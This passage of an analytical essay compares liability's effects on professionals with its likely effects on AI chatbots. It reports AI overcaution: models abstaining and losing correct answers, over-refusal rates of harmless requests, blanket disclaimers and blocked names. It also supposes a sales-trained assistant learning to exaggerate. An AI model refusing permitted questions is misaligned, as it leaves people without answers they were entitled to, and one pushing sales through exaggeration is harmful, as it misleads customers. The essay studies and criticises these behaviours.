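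GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. For every 100 questions, caution removed about 23 wrong answers and 34 right ones. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. In the points model, this much caution improves the score only if a wrong answer loses more than about one and a half times the points a right one earns.

Part of the contrast with GPT-5-mini comes from the format, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The instructions also differed. But "better to be safe than sorry" is close to what a cautious legal department might ask for, and here it made the model much more guarded but barely more accurate.

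The researchers also showed that a developer could easily produce this result on purpose. In Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, they strengthened or weakened the internal activity associated with confidence. The share of questions the model declined to answer ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered ranged only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

This waste of right answers is avoidable, because a model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is right. On the questions used for calibration, GPT-4o's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. It abstained mainly when its confidence was low, but there was no sharp cut-off, and even at around 77% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer. A company could keep more of the right answers by setting an explicit confidence threshold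 for answering and checking the result.

Abstaining for lack of knowledge differs from over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests because they look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) measured over-refusal with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. By 2025 Anthropic was reporting that its new models refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show how large the improvement was, but over-refusal has clearly become less of a problem for some developers.

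Liability is most likely to suppress good answers to ordinary questions about leases, symptoms or debts, and neither measure covers these. A model could pass both tests and still refer everyone with a legal question to a lawyer, including people who can't afford one.

### Disclaimers and stated doubt

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found few disclaimers in medical answers, where they should be common if fear of lawsuits leads to disclaimers. They tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

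| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The study also covered 1,500 medical images, for which it reports a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of only four models from that year, and the study's own rates for it ranged from 26% to 69% depending on the type of image. The result for written questions does not have this problem, though its starting figure comes from a single model.

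Companies' legal exposure was growing over these years, so the decline counts against the simple prediction that more legal risk means more disclaimers. It doesn't show that companies ignored the risk. They may have decided that a notice like the one under ChatGPT's chat window was enough, and Sharma and colleagues wouldn't have seen such a notice because they accessed the models through APIs. They also didn't count advice to consult a doctor, which newer models may have given instead of disclaimers. They could not determine what caused the decline because companies don't publish the relevant design decisions.

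Users may not have lost much. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can easily be fatal. Its disclaimers followed the topic more than the risk of error. For images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, which is roughly what one would want if disclaimers expressed doubt. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting them would be useful, but putting one in every answer is blanket hedging, which people soon stop reading.

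People do rely less on a particular answer when the AI system expresses doubt about it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included first-person phrases like the one in the title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect. The first-person wording reduced reliance on wrong answers, but many participants still accepted them.

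Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how accurate a model's standard answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a rule that rewarded wording that matches the model's confidence would probably help users more than one that a standing disclaimer could satisfy.

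### Blocked names and a withdrawn model

Developers have reacted most visibly to complaints over false statements about particular people. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had reported the bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation.

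A block of this kind stops the system from saying anything about a person, whether true or false. A student couldn't get a summary of Turley's published work, and the system couldn't discuss other people who shared a blocked name. In the points model, the company had set the threshold for those names above 100%, so no answer could meet it. The law on public figures rewards such blocks because they also prevent further false stories.

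The blocks are weak evidence about the effects of liability, though. OpenAI attributed the best-known block, on the name David Mayer, to a mistake by one of its tools and soon removed it. Other blocks might have followed privacy requests under European law, which people can make without threatening a lawsuit. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for each name.

In the autumn of 2025, Google reacted more broadly to a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn. She wrote that Gemma, the company's family of open models, had answered a question about her by inventing a rape allegation, with links that didn't support it. She called this defamation and demanded an explanation. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try the company's models. It said it had built Gemma for developers and had never meant people to use it for factual questions.

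Withdrawing Gemma from the website did not make the model more accurate, and developers could still download it or use it through Google's programming interface. The withdrawal was a sensible precaution because it took the model away from the people most likely to mistake its output for fact, but it also ended access for people who had been using the website for harmless tasks.

Blackburn never had to sue. As a senator, she could embarrass Google at hearings and help write laws against it, and she had recently raised Starbuck's lawsuit with the company at a hearing. Google may have been responding to the threat of liability, political pressure, bad publicity, or people's misuse of the product. A private person with the same complaint might have waited much longer for Google to act.

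Both episodes fit the prediction that companies will choose the cheapest effective response, as doctors do when they order needless tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Neither shows what the company would have done without the legal threat. Researchers could better estimate the effect of liability by asking the same model the same questions from two neighbouring states, before and after one of them changed its law. A model can give fewer wrong answers by becoming more accurate or by refusing more often, so they would need to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

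## What legal duties did to human advertisers and advisers

Economists have compared states to test how liability affects the people who sell annuities and treat heart patients, but nobody has yet done this for chatbots. Most of these studies measure what an adviser did, such as which product a broker sold or how many tests a doctor ordered. Only the surveys of advertising counted false statements, so the rest is only indirect evidence about honesty.

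### Annuities and the duty to put clients first

A variable annuity is a retirement product in which the buyer pays an insurance company and later receives an income that depends on how some investments perform. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the US Department of Labor proposed in 2016 to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%.

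Brokers might have moved their clients to cheaper annuities or stopped selling them annuities. Egan and colleagues also found that sales became more sensitive to expenses, which would not have happened if brokers had simply sold less of everything. The main weakness of this evidence is that the proposal was national, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in the annuity market at the time. Brokers were also responding to a rule that a federal appeals court struck down in 2018.

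Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, avoid that problem by comparing states, whose courts differ on which advisers owe a fiduciary duty. They used records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out some years after purchase. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or about $250 a year on $100,000 in savings. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

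Products improved, but some advice disappeared. Whether that was a good trade depends partly on which firms stayed out of the market. A duty can raise a firm's fixed costs, such as compliance staff, which deters good and bad firms alike. It can also make poor advice more expensive to give, which mainly deters firms that depend on it. Either effect could explain the results, so Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate them and found that both mattered. When they simulated stricter duties, the quality of advice kept rising.

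The simulations are less certain than the comparison between states, because they depend on the model. Sales records also leave out people who bought nothing, such as someone who couldn't find an adviser and left her savings in a bank account.

### Lawsuits against doctors

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that had directly limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, hospital spending fell by 5–9% relative to other states, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The threat of liability had apparently led doctors to do more for their patients without making them noticeably healthier.

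That result may not be robust. *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited* (Paik, Black and Hyman, 2017) re-examined the same reforms. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, the fall in spending almost disappears once the analysis controls for more differences between states. In nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005, hospital spending did not change significantly, while Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older people) spent 4–5% more on services that physicians direct. One possible reason is that some doctors protect themselves by avoiding risky patients and procedures, and a cap makes them more willing to take these on. But the study did not look at what the doctors were doing differently.

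Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a cleaner comparison in the American military. Service members on active duty cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their families can, and everyone can sue if the treatment takes place in a civilian hospital. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how the researchers used records on nearly 12 million people:

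1. They compared active-duty patients treated on base, who couldn't sue, with those treated off base, who could.
2. They subtracted the difference between the two settings for patients who could sue in both.
3. They checked the result against closures of base hospitals, which had moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers call the spending result only suggestive, and they found no evidence that these patients did worse. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and active-duty patients are healthier than average, so these figures might differ elsewhere.

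Defensive medicine therefore looks real but fairly small. A clinical review, also called *Defensive Medicine*, cites an estimate of 2.8% of American health costs in 2008, or $55 billion. The broadest survey of this research, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), concludes that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the amount of care without harming patients, and increased the supply of doctors. A hospital association in Kentucky, whose members would benefit from such caps, helped pay for the survey. Not all of its findings help the hospitals' case, though, because the evidence on diagnostic tests, where defensive medicine should be easiest to find, is mixed.

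The missing health benefit matters more for AI than the wasted money, since malpractice law is supposed to make doctors more careful. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, points to how poorly penalties match fault. Only one in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, and five-sixths of the cases that ended in compensation showed no evidence of negligence. A doctor facing those odds has much more reason to worry about patients who might sue than about her own mistakes.

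### Weight-loss advertisements

In 2003 the FTC's "Red Flag" campaign asked newspapers, magazines and broadcasters to reject weight-loss advertisements containing any of seven claims that could not be true. One was that a product causes substantial weight loss however much the customer eats. The FTC explained at the launch that screening was voluntary, so the campaign did not impose a new legal duty. But advertisers already had a duty not to deceive, and the agency wanted the media to help enforce it.

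The FTC's *2004 Weight-Loss Advertising Survey* (2005) compared advertisements from before and after the Red Flag campaign. The share making at least one of the seven Red Flag claims fell from 49% in 2001 to 15% in early 2004. When the FTC compared the same magazines in both years, it found slightly more weight-loss advertisements but fewer with Red Flag claims, so the fall was not just the result of choosing different publications.

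The survey is still weak evidence. The agency was judging its own campaign from a sample of 293 advertisements (SupplySide Supplement Journal, *FTC Survey Shows Drop in False Weight-Loss Claims*), and NutraIngredients' *FTC flags success over false weight-loss ads* (2005) calls the survey "non-scientific". It had no comparison group, such as advertisements for a product the campaign didn't cover. An advertiser could also replace a listed claim with a vaguer one that misled people just as much. It is doubtful that the improvement lasted. Avery and Eisenberg's 2021 study of magazine and television advertisements from 2010 and 2011 is titled *Missing the Mark*.

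### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Legislators who don't want to ban a conflict of interest often require the adviser to disclose it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with a game in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar. Advisers got a better look at the jar than the guessers, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When advisers disclosed this conflict, people did not discount the biased advice enough, and the advisers could give even more biased advice.

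A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic: an adviser who expects clients to discount her advice exaggerates to compensate. The other is "moral licensing", where the adviser feels it is acceptable to take advantage of a client who has been warned.

The obvious weakness of the coin game is that its advisers, unlike professionals, have no licence, regular clients or fear of being sued. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these are often the unrealistic experiments, because they make it unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest often believes her own advice, and so does her patient. Their point is fair, though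 Cain is also defending his earlier results.

Reputation might do part of what legal duties are meant to do. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a similar coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But advisers lose clients over bad advice only if the clients find out it was bad, and someone who overpaid for an annuity may never find out.

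Companies list more risks in their filings when the warnings can protect them from lawsuits. A US statute of 1995 shields listed companies from investors' lawsuits over failed forecasts if they accompany the forecasts with "meaningful cautionary statements". Judges are supposed to reject warnings so general that any company could copy them. But listing one more risk does a company almost no harm and might spare it a lawsuit. Risk sections grew so long that in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to add a summary to any section of more than 15 pages, and to put generic risks under a separate heading.

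Courts can still hold a company liable if it warned that something might happen when it knew that it already had. A comparable case for chatbots would be a developer that displays "can make mistakes" while knowing that its model is usually wrong about a particular drug.

### What separated better conduct from defensive conduct

Laws and markets differed in many ways across these fields, so the comparison in the table is only suggestive.

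| Setting | Can others check the fault? | What caution costs the adviser | Does a warning excuse it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annuity sales under a fiduciary duty | Fairly easily, from fees and commissions | A lost sale | Not automatically | Better products, fewer firms |
| Hospital care under malpractice law | With difficulty | Very little, since insurers pay for extra tests | No | More care, no clear gain in health |
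| Weight-loss advertisements | Easily, for seven listed claims | The media lose the advertiser's fee | No | Far fewer listed claims, at least at first |
| Experiments with disclosed conflicts | Not by the client at the time | Lower earnings | In advisers' minds, perhaps | Sometimes more biased advice |
| Company forecasts | Usually only later | Almost nothing, if caution means more warnings | Often | Long lists of risks |

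Legal duties work better when faults are easy to check. An editor can compare an advertisement with a list of seven claims in a few minutes, and an annuity's fees are in its contract. A missed diagnosis may take years of litigation and rival experts to resolve, and the result often seems to be wrong, judging by the compensation figures. When penalties fall on careful and careless doctors almost alike, they discourage treating patients more than they discourage carelessness.

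When a duty is easy to check, people improve what is checked, but not necessarily anything else. The Red Flag campaign reduced the use of seven claims, but that doesn't show it reduced deception in general. A chatbot duty based on a fixed list of questions would have the same problem, because companies could improve the answers to those questions without making the chatbot more truthful overall.

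Excessive caution also has to carry a penalty. Kessler blames insurance for much of defensive medicine, because neither the doctor nor the patient pays much for an extra test. His later work with McClellan offers a rough check on this. At least for patients with milder heart disease, limits on liability reduced defensive practice by less in areas where managed-care plans, which try to hold down spending, were common, apparently because the plans had already removed some of the needless care. The plans provided the penalty for overcaution, which is *u* in the previous section's threshold model.

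A broker who sells nothing earns nothing, and this penalty probably helps explain why brokers switched to better products. But 16% fewer firms entered the market, which suggests that some will leave when the duty costs more than the business is worth.

Warnings did the most harm when they allowed the adviser to carry on as before. A fiduciary has to do more than disclose a commission. When an adviser only has to disclose it, the client must correct for the bias herself, and the experiments suggest that she usually corrects too little.

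### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Doctors protect themselves from liability mostly by doing more, because somebody else pays for the tests. A chatbot that refuses to answer, or tells everyone to see a professional, is doing less. That is closer to a doctor avoiding difficult patients, and there is less evidence on that behaviour. We therefore can't use the 5% figure from military hospitals to estimate how many useful answers liability would suppress.

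An AI model's error rate should be much easier to measure than a human professional's. Suppose one surgeon makes serious errors in 1% of operations and another in 2%. After 100 operations each, the expected difference is one error, which could easily be luck. A developer can test a model on 10,000 questions before release. At the same error rates, the better model would be expected to make 100 errors and the worse one 200. A regulator could base penalties on those rates, and the penalties would match fault far more closely than malpractice awards do. This works only if the test questions have known answers and resemble what people really ask.

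An AI developer's response to a legal duty matters more than a single broker's, for better or worse, because it affects far more people. A broker who starts recommending cheaper annuities helps her own clients, while a developer who corrects a model helps everyone who uses it. But if the developer's lawyers insist on blocking questions about symptoms, millions of people lose those answers on the same day. Few companies build the leading models, so losing even one could matter more than losing a few annuity sellers. Fixed compliance costs would be a particular concern because the largest developers can absorb them most easily.

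Kessler and McClellan found that doctors who had faced a malpractice claim, especially a recent one, were more likely to say that legal pressure had changed how they practised. The lesson is largely limited to the doctor who was sued. A developer that learns from a complaint can retrain the model and change every copy, though a correction in one area may cause new errors in another. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a company to fix a known fault than to expect a whole profession to learn from one doctor's lawsuit.

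The results of the disclosure experiments could carry over to AI systems through a different mechanism. A "Sponsored" label probably doesn't make a model feel morally licensed to exaggerate, although it might have that effect on the employees who design its sales instructions. But a model could learn to exaggerate without that feeling. If a developer trains an assistant to maximise sales and then adds a label that makes customers more sceptical, further training may reward answers that push harder to compensate. An investigator could test for this by comparing the assistant's answers before and after the developer added the label.

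The annuity studies probably apply best to AI assistants whose operators earn referral fees, since those operators have the same conflict of interest as a broker on commission. They are much weaker evidence about hallucinations, because commissions aren't what cause a chatbot to invent a date.
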